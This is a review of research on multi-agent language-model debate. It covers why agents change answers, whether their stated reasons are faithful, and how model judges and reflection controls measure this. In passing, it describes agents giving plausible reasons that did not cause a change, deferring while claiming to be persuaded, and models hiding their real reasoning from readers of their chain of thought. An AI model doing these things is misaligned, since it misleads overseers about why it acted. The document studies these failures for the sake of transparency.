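# Reasoning transparency in conversations between language-model agents: unexplained reversals, deference and the trustworthiness of stated reasons

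## What does it mean for an agent to explain a change of position?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers now often have several models, or several copies of one, work on the same task and exchange messages before settling on a result. Each model with a role and a turn in the conversation is an agent. An agent's position is the answer, score or option it states at a given turn. A change of position between turns is a reversal, which some papers call a flip.

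Discussion between agents is meant to produce some reversals. If no agent ever changed its position, a vote on their first answers would work just as well. But a person reading the transcript often cannot work out why an agent changed its position. The transcript may contain no reason, a reason that is irrelevant to the change, or a good reason that did not cause it.

### How a conversation between agents runs

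The agents communicate only through a controlling program, which calls the model once for each turn and assembles the input for each call. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical arrangement with three copies of one model. In the opening round, each agent receives only the question and gives its answer. The program then sends each agent the question, its own previous response and the other two agents' responses, and asks for a new final answer. The main runs repeat this step three times.

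The procedure is called multi-agent debate and goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Their prompt listed the other agents' solutions and asked for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents". When they reworded the prompt to present these opinions only as "additional advice", the debates lasted longer. How readily an agent changes its position therefore depends partly on the experimenter's wording.

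The experiments also differ in what agents see of their peers' responses. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, show agents their peers' answers alone in one condition and with full reasoning in another. In *When Order Matters* (2026), the agents speak in sequence, so the second sees the first's response and the third sees both. Many of these experiments also include a reflection control, in which the agent answers again without seeing any peer's response. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether a peer caused a change or it would have happened anyway.

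The prompt also limits how much explanation an agent can give. In *When Order Matters*, the update prompt includes an instruction to explain reasoning "very briefly". In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents decide whether a case should proceed, and under one prompt they must answer in exactly two lines, each containing only a label. An agent following that instruction cannot explain a reversal, so the lack of an explanation is not evidence that it had no reason.

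### What agents write, and who reads it

An agent's rationale is the reasons it writes for its position, whether in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) or in its message to the other agents. In the debates of Du and colleagues, these were the same text, because each agent worked through the problem in its response and its peers received all of it. Newer reasoning models write their chain of thought separately, and far fewer people see it.

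OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning but offers an optional summary. Anthropic's documentation says that developers see only a summary of a Claude model's raw chain of thought, and that many Claude models return no summary by default. Reasoning is more accessible in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how such a model writes its reasoning into a channel separate from its final message, where whoever runs the model can read it.

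Outside evaluators sometimes get more access to a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a pilot assessment in which developers shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. They also explain that companies are cautious about sharing because competitors could train their own models on the chains of thought, which sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

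The agent itself may lose its chain of thought between turns. OpenAI's service discards the reasoning between the steps of an ordinary conversation, and the company instructs developers who use gpt-oss to drop it once the model has sent its final message. Programs that use Anthropic's models, however, pass the reasoning blocks back in later turns. An agent that has lost its reasoning enters the second round with only its earlier message. If someone then asks why it chose its first answer, it has to reconstruct the reason.

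Peers usually receive an agent's message and little more. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), each agent produces four things at every turn: a reply to the previous speaker, a label for how far it agrees with that speaker, its current choice among the answer options, and a paragraph explaining its view. Only the reply reaches the other agents, so an agent can switch its choice without any peer knowing. An agent can also change its reasons without changing its choice. In one exchange about whether university matters more for boys than for girls, an agent accepts two corrections to its reasons and rewrites its paragraph, but keeps its answer.

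Commercial systems can be even more closed. Agent2Agent is an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors work together, and Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents it as suited to agents that share no memory, tools or context. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes the default as opaque execution, meaning that an agent may reveal its internal reasoning to the others but doesn't have to.

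The final report comes last and goes to whoever commissioned the work. Qian's software can pass a debate to a "chairman", another model that combines the members' views into one answer. A person who receives only the report may not learn that the members disagreed.

### Three agents mark an essay

In this invented case, three agents mark a school essay about farming on a scale from 1 to 5. The marking scheme awards a clearly argued essay a 4 if it gives a source for every figure and a 3 if it does not.

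Each marker first works alone. The first gives a 4 and writes "clear argument, well organised". The second gives a 3 and lists several faults: a rainfall figure with no source, a thin conclusion and some misspellings. The third gives a 3 and calls the essay adequate. The program then shows each marker what the others wrote. The first marker replies "Good point" and changes its mark to 3, while the others keep theirs. The final report reads "The markers agreed on a 3." At least four things may have gone wrong here, and they are easy to confuse because the transcript looks the same in each case.

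The trouble may start with the first mark, which looks arbitrary. The comment "Clear argument, well organised" would suit a 3 as well as a 4, since it leaves out the sources, which determine the difference between the two marks. If the same marker had been run again on the same essay, it might have given a 3 straight away. This is a realistic possibility. Hao and colleagues, whose experiments mainly use OpenAI's model GPT-4o, put each of 198 difficult science questions to a model three times with an identical prompt and no peers. Two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. If the 4 was partly luck, asking why the marker gave it up wrongly assumes that the marker had something keeping it at 4.

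The move from 4 to 3 is also an unexplained reversal, meaning a change for which the visible text contains no relevant reason. The other markers made several points, and "Good point" does not identify which one is meant or connect it to the marking scheme.

The same thing happens at greater length in real debates. In a worked example from Du and colleagues, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest. One of them answers 560 because it has miscounted the emeralds. In the next round it changes its answer to 595, which is correct, and writes that it agrees with the second agent about the number of rubies and the total. But the two had already agreed about the rubies, and the explanation does not mention its mistake with the emeralds.

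The first marker may instead have dropped its 4 because two others had a 3, and not because of any point they made. That is deference, which means adopting another speaker's position because of who holds it, or how many do, rather than because of the argument. Deference can be sensible, for instance when the other markers have a better record. The failure in the essay case is that the marker does not acknowledge deferring, and "good point" suggests that an argument persuaded the marker. Researchers who see only that an agent ended on an answer another agent had given use a more neutral term, peer adoption, which leaves the cause open.

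The hardest failure to notice is when an agent gives a good reason for changing its position, but that reason did not produce the change. Suppose the first marker had instead written: "The rainfall figure has no source, and a 4 requires sources, so I am changing to a 3." A reader would have no complaint. Yet the marker might have moved to 3 even if the figure had come with a source, because the two other marks were enough. Batra and colleagues point out that a transcript alone cannot establish what in a peer's message changed an agent's decision. That takes an experiment, such as a rerun with the other marks hidden.

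### Followable, faithful and justified

We need three separate terms of praise for rationales that avoid these failures. A rationale is followable if a reader can see from it how the agent got from the old position to the new one. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) split a similar idea into two separately scored parts in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A reply of "Good point" is entirely legible but covers none of the reasoning. They wrote these definitions for chains of thought on hard problems. When an agent reverses its position, the reader also needs to know what became of the old one.

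A chain of thought can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Emmons and colleagues count a chain of thought as legible even if it is confused or pursues wrong approaches, and they give full marks for coverage to one that includes an explicit statement that the model picked an option at random. A reader of that statement knows how the model reached its answer and that the answer deserves little trust.

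A rationale is faithful if it reports what produced the position. The term comes from research on explaining the output of language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a system in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, explains each decision. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system decided.

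Davies and Bearman list this kind of after-the-fact justification as one way in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. In another, the model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words do not reflect the computation. A model may also hide its real reasoning in patterns of wording that an ordinary reader would miss. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through indirect measures. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from these measures can vary across tasks and models.

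A change is justified if the evidence on the question supports the new position better than the old one. For the essay, that evidence is the text and the marking scheme, not the number of markers on each side. What the agent wrote about the change does not affect whether it is justified.

Each of the three can hold without the other two, as these variants of the invented case show. In all of them, the first marker moves from 4 to 3.

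| What the first marker writes | The rainfall figure | What caused the move | Followable | Faithful | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The rainfall figure has no source, and a 4 requires sources." | Has a source, in a footnote | The two other marks of 3 | Yes | No | No |
| "I changed because of the second marker's message." | Has a source, in a footnote | The second marker's message | No | Yes | No |
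| "Good point." | Has no source | The two other marks of 3 | No | No | Yes |
| "The rainfall figure has no source, and a 4 requires sources." | Has no source | The missing source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top and bottom rows contain the same sentence. A reader who has the essay can find the footnote to learn whether the change was justified, but rereading won't reveal whether the sentence is faithful. A rationale can also have two of these properties without the third. If the marker had written "Two of the three of us gave a 3, so I will too", and that had been the cause, its rationale would have been followable and faithful even if the essay deserved a 4.

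### What a reader does with reasons

How much each property matters depends on what the reader wants to do. The simplest use of a reason is to check the decision. A teacher who reads that the rainfall figure has no source can open the essay and look. For this purpose, the reason must be specific enough to check against the essay, which "Good point" is not, but it hardly matters whether the missing source influenced the marker's decision.

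Contesting a decision requires more. Suppose the pupil appeals and points to the footnote. If the marker gave a 3 because a source seemed to be missing, the appeal should restore the 4. If the marker simply followed the other two, the pupil has refuted only the stated reason, and the mark may well stay at 3.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, want AI decisions to be open to this sort of challenge. In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition the drug treats. If a physician adds that this patient cannot safely take the drug, the system can reverse its recommendation, because a separate solver computes the conclusion from the listed arguments. This design ensures that the stated reasons produce the decision. When agents converse in ordinary prose, nothing guarantees that their stated reasons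 produced their decisions.

People also use reasons to predict, which is where faithfulness matters most. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that doctors may accept a system's unfaithful explanation without checking it and then treat patients wrongly. The essay case has lower stakes but works the same way. A teacher who has read "no source, so a 3" will expect the next clearly argued essay without sources to get a 3 as well. If the marker actually follows the majority, that essay will get whatever the other two markers give it.

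## How is an unexplained change detected and scored?

Researchers check separately whether an agent changed its position and whether it explained the change. A change is easy to find when agents choose among fixed options, because a program can compare the answers from one turn to the next. When agents state their positions in prose, a judge has to decide whether two paragraphs reach the same conclusion. Qian uses a language model as the judge and has it distinguish a new conclusion from an old one with adjusted reasons. Two different models made the same decision in 48 of 50 comparisons.

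Scoring the stated reason for a change is harder than detecting the change. Researchers either rate the reason against written criteria or sort it into categories, and they often use another language model to do this.

### Rating the reasons

A model judge is a language model that scores text from other models, using criteria (a rubric) that the researcher puts in its prompt. *MIND* (Do, Yoon and Jung, 2026) uses one to assess simulated travel negotiations, in which two to four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, plan a trip one item at a time. Each agent has a private score from 1 to 10 for how much it cares about an item. In the full system, agents adjust their tone to this score and estimate how much the others care from their wording. The baseline leaves out both steps.

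The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the final plans and samples of conversation from both versions. It picks a winner on each of five criteria, then an overall winner:

- **Negotiation rationality:** whether the process was logical and reflected the preferences that mattered most to each agent.
- **Preference alignment:** how well the result fits what each traveller originally wanted.
- **Reason-value validity:** whether the stated reason supports the proposed value.
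- **Opinion change justification:** whether an agent that changes its position gives a reason that is "clear and valid", and whether an agent that keeps its position defends it convincingly.
- **Fluency and naturalness:** whether the conversation reads like a real group discussing a trip.

In experiments covering 201 negotiations, the judge preferred the full system 68.3% of the time overall, 68.8% on rationality and 72.4% on fluency. Do and colleagues give no separate figure for opinion change justification, the most relevant criterion here. A high win rate would not show that the agents explained their reversals well, since the judge has to pick a winner even when both conversations are poor. Do and colleagues also instructed the judge to give no reasoning, so nobody can check the basis for its choices. They report that people who evaluated a sample broadly agreed with the judge, but publish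 no numbers.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports another weakness of comparing pairs: model judges apply different standards to the same question depending on which two answers they see. Having the judge write out its criteria beforehand reduced the problem substantially. The fixed criteria in MIND may have had a similar effect.

One of the published negotiations contains the kind of reversal a judge should catch. The group is choosing a minimum review score for its accommodation. A voter rejects 4.0 and suggests 3.5. The proposer keeps 4.0, saying it ensures quality, and the voter agrees, writing "I believe we can find a good option that meets our expectations". It doesn't explain why it gave up 3.5. In a private note, the voter had put its own firmness at 5 and estimated the proposer's at 7. The researchers' prompt told agents to give way if their preference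 was weaker but forbade them to reveal these scores, which made an unexplained reversal likely.

Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints*, rate conversations on a fixed scale instead of comparing them. They had two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, write discussions of controversial topics among four to six speakers, each with an assigned stance. Two human annotators rated 96 conversations for stance evolution on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average scores ranged from 4.29 to 4.73 depending on the model and generation method. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated 800 conversations, with averages from 4.46 to 4.68.

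These high scores are weak evidence about reversals. The definition rewards speakers who never change their stance as much as those whose stance evolves in a realistic and logical way, so a conversation without any change of stance can get full marks.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale that measures only how well a response justifies its claims. A response scores 1 if it makes assertions without explaining them, 2 if it supports at least one claim but the reasoning is shallow or repetitive, and 3 if it makes several claims and connects each to evidence and to what follows from it. The judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the agent's instructions, the task and the response, and is instructed to ignore whether the agent's position is correct. It also flags severe failures such as invented evidence or a major contradiction.

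So far the only results are for essay scoring. The debating agents, which run on GPT-4o-mini, have fixed roles. One argues for an essay's strengths and the other for its weaknesses, and neither is supposed to change its mind. To apply the scale to reversals, a researcher would also need to require that the response address the old position. Otherwise an agent could earn a 3 by arguing well for its new answer without mentioning the one it dropped.

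Keramati and colleagues also looked for signs of weak reasoning that can be detected without reading it. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment, and these probabilities give a rough measure of its confidence. A companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), reports that confidence correlated with the judged quality of justifications at 0.35 and 0.28 for the supportive agent on two sets of essays, and at 0.27 and 0.23 for the critical agent. These correlations are modest, and each is the best result from many confidence measures tried on the same data, so they would probably be lower on new essays.

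### Coding what each turn does

Researchers can also label each turn by its role in the argument, without rating its quality. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) did this for a system that scores school essays from 1 to 6. Five agents, all running on the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B, each speak once. One proposes a score, the next gathers evidence, another connects that evidence to the rubric, a fourth can challenge the score, and the last decides. Two human coders labelled every turn using a set of ten codes from an established scheme for analysing arguments between people, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

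| Type of move | Codes |
|---|---|
| Starting points | Assertion (states a belief); proposition (calls for discussion or action) |
| Developing points | Elaboration (gives evidence or clarification); amplification (draws an explicit inference); justification (appeals to norms, values or rules of logic) |
| Convergence | Agreement; acknowledgement (recognises a point without accepting it) |
| Prompts for a reply | Objection (denies a statement); challenge (raises a problem that needs an answer); response (defends a statement that someone has refuted) |

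A turn can have several codes. If an agent writes "Good point" and gives a new mark, the turn shows agreement but none of the developing moves, so a researcher could search the coded transcripts for that combination. But the codes do not measure how good a reason is. The coders' example of justification is a turn that assigns a 2 "because it has a vague, very limited, or poorly supported point of view", which repeats the rubric without pointing to anything in the essay.

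The essay-scoring system initially matched the human score on 20 of 72 essays. Khatri and colleagues mapped which codes (labels for moves such as justification or agreement) occurred together in each debate between agents. When the final score was right, justification tended to appear alongside agreement, elaboration and assertion. When it was wrong, agents more often proposed scores, challenged them and replied without referring to the rubric. Counting the codes would have largely missed this difference, because both groups of debates contained much the same ones. The pattern does not prove that poor argument caused the errors, since some essays may be hard to score and also give agents more to argue about.

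Khatri and colleagues then rewrote the prompts so that the agent that connects evidence to the rubric had to name a criterion before applying it, and only two of the agents could propose scores. Turns with justification rose from 52 to 225 out of 360, while objections fell from 57 to 12. Accuracy rose from 27.78% to 40.28%. The new prompts fixed 17 wrong scores and made 8 correct ones wrong. The improvement is significant on the one-sided test they used (p = 0.036), but a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.07. The experiment had no single-agent baseline, so it cannot show whether the gain required debate.

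The rewrite also removed the pattern that had separated accurate from inaccurate debates. The system still got 43 essays wrong, and its debates about them now looked almost exactly like the successful ones. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have just made every debate sound as though it followed the rubric. If so, when an agent cites a criterion, a reader can tell that the agent followed its instructions but not whether the score is right.

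### Coding the reason for giving up

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) focuses on the moment when an agent abandons a commitment. It adapts the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent answers "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ends the run. The study includes 84,540 runs with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The runs varied in the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before answering.

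Roughly one run in six ended early. For each of these, the researchers collected the thought the agent had written just before eating. Two researchers read 100 of these rationales and devised seven categories, then had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort the full set of 14,025. They excluded 245 that fitted no category. Of the remaining 13,780, 37.4% cited impulse or craving and 34.4% weighed costs against benefits. The rest cited self-control or duty (12.8%), fatigue (10.6%), other agents' behaviour (2.5%), a misunderstanding of the rules (1.6%) or a special opportunity (0.8%).

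Not all of these are reversals, because about 6% of all runs ended in the opening minute, when the agent had little or no established pattern of waiting. Agents cited impulse in 42.6% of rationales in the first six steps but in only 16.0% in the last six, where they weighed costs and benefits in 42.4%.

Bogdanov and colleagues also checked whether rationales contradicted themselves, using a program that flagged any containing both a statement in favour of waiting and one in favour of eating. They compared the contradiction rate with reasoning density, the number of words such as "because", "if" and "but" per hundred words. The rate was 0.43% in the quarter of rationales with the lowest density, 1.54% and 1.15% in the next two quarters, and 1.89% in the densest.

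The contradiction rate more than quadrupled from the least dense quarter of rationales to the densest, but the relationship is very weak. The correlation was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and over 98% of even the densest rationales contained no contradiction. Some of the increase may come from how the program works. It would count "I should wait, but I'll eat it now because I want it" as a contradiction, although the reasoning is easy to follow, and would also give the sentence a high density score for containing "but" and "because".

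The mix of models matters too. By the published rates, Mistral's Devstral Small produced nearly a third of all the contradictions but less than a tenth of the rationales, and its reasoning was among the densest. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability. Their data support this, but the correlation is far too weak to make elaborate reasoning a warning sign.

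### What the text cannot show

Some agents cited fatigue, but a language model does not get tired over twenty short turns. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the way people talk about waiting, or that the task makes this kind of excuse seem natural. The label "fatigue" accurately describes what the agent wrote, but almost certainly not why it ate the marshmallow. More careful coding would not fix this, because the coders are already reading the text correctly.

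The rationales that cite other agents are harder to interpret. When agents could see one another, 5.0% of the rationales mentioned what others had done, and none did when agents were alone. Yet seeing others made almost no difference to how often agents ate. Agents may have cited their peers only as an excuse, or seeing peers may have encouraged some agents to eat and others to wait, so that the effects cancelled out. Deciding between these explanations requires an experiment that changes what the agent sees, such as a reflection control.

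Transcript scores also do not establish whether an explanation helps the people who read it. Only studies with readers can test that.

### How far model judges agree with people

Several of these studies compared their judges' decisions with people's. The usual measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct for chance. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

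| Study | What the judge decided | Who checked it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | How far a reply agrees with the previous speaker | An author, on 50 replies | Kappa 0.80 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Which type of reason an agent gave | Two authors, on 200 rationales | Kappa 0.83 |
| Penzo and colleagues | Whether speakers keep their assigned stance | Two annotators, on 96 conversations | Alpha 0.78 and 0.81 |
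| Penzo and colleagues | Whether each stance evolves plausibly or stays consistent | The same two annotators | Alpha 0.29 and 0.27 |

The judges are good at identifying what a text contains but much worse at deciding whether a change makes sense, which a score for unexplained reversals requires. People also find this difficult. Agreement between the two annotators was only 0.49 on stance evolution, compared with 0.81 on keeping the assigned stance. Penzo and colleagues used o3-mini, an older model, and a newer one might do better. But none of these studies reports how well a judge matches people on MIND's criterion, which is whether the reason for a change is clear and valid.

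Adding more model judges does not necessarily help. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition on automated debate, reports that leading models often agree strongly with one another when judging debates. This is partly because models from the same family learned from similar data. Their consensus did not reliably match the competition's official scores, and the gap was widest for "quality", the principle that speakers should say only what they believe and can support.

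### One reply, three scores

The seriousness of an unexplained reversal depends on how it is measured. The marker who wrote "Good point" and moved an essay from a 4 to a 3 can be assessed in three ways. An accuracy score compares the final mark with the right one. The justification scale from *The Confident Liar* rates the explanation, regardless of the right mark. A third test reruns the marker without the others' comments to see whether it still changes the mark. This takes many reruns because answers vary by chance.

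Suppose that in some versions the marker writes a fuller reply: "The rainfall figure has no source. A 4 requires one for every figure, so my first mark was too high. The argument is still clear, which earns a 3." These invented cases give different verdicts:

| Reply | Right mark | Accuracy | Justification (1 to 3) | Did the change need a peer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good point." | 3 | Correct | 1 | Yes |
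| "Good point." | 3 | Correct | 1 | No |
| The fuller reply | 4, since a footnote gives the source | Wrong | 3, if the judge misses the footnote | Yes |
| The fuller reply | 3 | Correct | 3 | No |

On accuracy alone, only the third case fails. On justification, the third case does as well as the fourth, and the two "Good point" replies score lowest. Someone deciding whether the discussion was worth paying for would look at the last column. In the second and fourth cases, the marker would have reached a 3 just by rereading the essay. A change that needed a peer is neither good nor bad in itself, since the marker may have learned something from the others or only followed them.

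Combining such scores into one number hides these differences. Keramati and colleagues add the justification score to two others, for following instructions and for citing specific evidence. A response that gets full marks on those two but explains nothing can still score 7 out of 9. In MIND, the judge chooses an overall winner without stated weights, so even the researchers do not know how much a clear reason counted. Reporting accuracy and justification side by side avoids both problems.

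### When a correct change still counts as a failure

The case for overlooking a missing reason is strongest when answers are easy to check. If agents are solving an equation and the user can verify the solution, a correct reversal is enough without an explanation. Penalising agents for silence could also encourage them to write explanations that add nothing. In the essay-scoring experiment, the revised prompts more than quadrupled the number of turns with justification, but most of the scores were still wrong.

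However, most people who use agents do not have the right answer. A researcher with an answer key can measure accuracy, but the teacher who receives the mark sees only that it changed. Without a stated reason, the teacher cannot tell a lucky reversal from a sound one. Khatri and colleagues go further and argue that an essay score means something only if the scorer can justify it against the rubric, so even a correct score is incomplete without an explanation.

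It therefore seems reasonable to count an unexplained but correct change as a failure when someone must rely on it without being able to check it, or when the person it affects is entitled to a reason. A pupil's grade meets both conditions. In other cases, a researcher can record the missing explanation without changing the accuracy score. The researcher should also allow for limits set by the prompt, such as the requirement in MIND that baseline agents give their reasons in 10 to 15 words.

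High accuracy can also make deference look harmless. A marker that always adopts the majority's mark will do well on any set of essays where the majority is usually right, but its accuracy will fall if the other markers get worse. Until then, a run of correct but unexplained reversals may be the only sign in the transcript that the marker is not reading the essays.

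## How often do agents change their answers with no peer involved?

An agent that reverses its position after reading its peers' messages might have done so anyway. Models change many of their answers when they look at a question a second time, even if they learn nothing new. Hao and colleagues built their experiment around a reflection control, in which agents take the second turn without peers, to find out how many answers change this way.

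### One first answer, three second rounds

The main experiment uses five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test covering subjects from law to physics. In the opening round, each agent answers alone. Hao and colleagues kept only the 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, for a total of 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each pair goes through the second round three times, always with the same first answer. In the reflection control, the prompt contains the question, the options, the agent's previous answer and an instruction to reconsider. A second version adds the four peers' answers, and a third also adds their reasoning. The instruction is the same in all three versions, and none includes the agent's own earlier reasoning, any mention of a majority or any information about the peers' reliability.

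The experimenters repeated the procedure on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, of which 105 produced disagreement. These are the shares of answers that changed:

| What the agent sees besides its own answer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reflection control) | 36.98% | 39.24% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 46.48% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 51.05% |

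About half the agents changed their answers after reading their peers' reasoning, but in the reflection control, which involved no peers, agents changed theirs nearly three-quarters as often. These rates are for contested questions, where the model is probably least certain, so agents would change fewer answers on typical questions.

### Sorting the 5,200 pairs

It is tempting to subtract one rate from another and conclude that peers' answers caused about 10 points of change and their reasoning another 4. But some agents change their answer when alone and keep it when they see their peers, which hides some of the agents that do the opposite. Hao and colleagues instead compared the three outcomes for each pair:

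| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other patterns, such as moving to an answer no peer had given | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

They call the 960 cases strict conformity. To calculate its rate, they leave out the 1,923 pairs in which the answer changed with no peers, because those agents might have changed anyway. The 960 cases are 29.3% of the remaining 3,277 pairs.

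When agents saw their peers' answers, 2,141 pairs ended on an answer a peer had given. In 1,181 of these (55%), the agent had also changed its answer in the reflection control, with no peer involved. Attributing all 2,141 pairs to peers would therefore have overstated their influence, although peers may still have affected which new answer the agents chose in those 1,181 pairs.

The 29.3% also can't separate peer influence from chance, because it relies on a single reflection run for each pair. Suppose that peers had no effect and every agent had a 37% chance of changing its answer on any run. Then 37% of the agents that kept their answers when reflecting alone would change them on the next run, and many could land on a peer's answer by chance. In reality, agents are nearly certain about some questions and close to 50/50 on others, so the rate of change due to chance would be lower than 37%.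 Repeated reflection runs could measure that rate.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the definition can also miss real influence, since an agent swayed by its peers does not count if it also changed its answer in its one reflection run. The ten-point rise in the overall rate avoids both problems and is better evidence that peers' answers matter, though it does not show what in a peer's message leads an agent to change its answer.

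### Chance, repetition and the word "reconsider"

Several things can make an agent change its answer even when no peer is involved. Hao and colleagues separated some of these causes using all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, including those the agents had agreed on.

They sent each prompt three times to measure how often answers change by chance, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed, as mentioned earlier. Most questions got the same answer every time. The disagreement came from 62 questions, and the published figures imply that 53 of these split two to one and 9 got three different answers.

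The researchers then showed the model one of its answers and prompted it again. It changed the answer 8.8% of the time when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% of the time when asked to "reconsider this question". The difference of 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 11.6) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The model disagreed with itself more often when it started afresh than when it was asked to answer again, probably because seeing its old answer makes it more likely to repeat it. An instruction to reconsider has the opposite effect, perhaps because the model takes it as a sign that the old answer was wrong. The main experiment used this instruction in all three conditions, so some of the 36.98% probably comes from the wording. The size of that share is unknown because the percentages come from different sets of questions and cannot be subtracted from one another.

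Other experiments put more pressure on the model to change its answer. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes follow-up prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong". "You are wrong" gives the model new information, even if that information is false, so the rate at which the model then changes its answer reflects its response to pressure as well as the stability of its answers.

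A model's answers vary by chance partly because it normally picks each word fragment at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how often the model departs from the most likely choice. Hao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should remove this randomness, yet the five copies of GPT-4o still disagreed on more than a fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions. Raising the temperature to 1 on GPQA-Diamond increased the change rate in the reflection control only from 39% to 47%.

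*STALE* (2026), a study of agents' memory, lists other possible causes, including how the provider's servers group requests into batches and differences between the services that run a model. Users of commercial products usually can't tell these causes apart. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated identical requests to three public web interfaces and could not determine whether the variation in answers came from the search results, the model or the provider's own experiments.

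The overall rate of change is much steadier than the individual answers, so a researcher can predict quite well how many answers will change but not which ones. Hao and colleagues reran the GPQA-Diamond experiment with the peers in a different order. The order cannot affect the reflection control, where agents see no peers, and the rate there was 39.8%, compared with 39.2% in the first run.

### Some models change far more than others

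Hao and colleagues ran the same reflection control on two other models. When told to reconsider contested MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. The comparison is not exact because each model had its own set of contested questions, those on which its copies initially disagreed. Copies of Qwen3-Plus disagreed on only 337 of the 4,900 questions, compared with 1,040 for GPT-4o.

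Qwen3-Plus's results also show why subtracting the reflection rate from the change rate doesn't measure peer influence. The model's change rate fell to 47.83% when it saw its peers' answers, so subtraction would give peers an influence of minus 26 points. Yet among the pairs that kept their answer when alone, about 39% adopted a peer's answer. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing peers' answers may limit how much an unstable model changes its answers, while also leading some of its agents to adopt those of their peers.

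Batra and colleagues found a similar spread among three small open-weight models. They had groups of three agents answer the same question over twelve rounds, with no contact. With Qwen3.5-9B, 80% of groups made no changes after the first turn. The share was 67% for Gemma-4-E4B but only 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the agents could read one another's responses, the shares rose to 90%, 88% and 70%. In these experiments, conversation reduced later changes, so agents that settle on their answers in a debate can still be unstable when answering alone.

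How often a model changes its answer can depend as much on the task as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) asked models to decide whether to keep or change an answer, without giving them new information. On one game, the Claude model changed its answer 98.7% of the time, far more often than the other models did or than it did on other games.

Hao and Batra did not run their reflection controls on the frontier models of 2026. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites growing evidence that larger and more capable models are not necessarily more stable. Some studies of newer models repeat identical requests, which measures random variation but not the effect of asking a model to reconsider.

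Rates of change can also be high in open-ended work. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight frontier models 100 customer comments and asked each model to list the main themes. They ran each of three questions ten times and compared every pair of lists from the same model. If two lists contain *K*₁ and *K*₂ themes, of which *M* match, their measure of change is

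1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂).

Two lists of five themes with two in common score 0.6. The averages ranged from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.706. These scores depend heavily on how loosely a program matches differently worded themes. In a follow-up with Claude Fable 5, the score for the same lists ranged from 0.357 with loose matching to 0.812 with strict matching. Many of the lists may have been acceptable despite their differences, since a set of comments can be summarised in more than one way.

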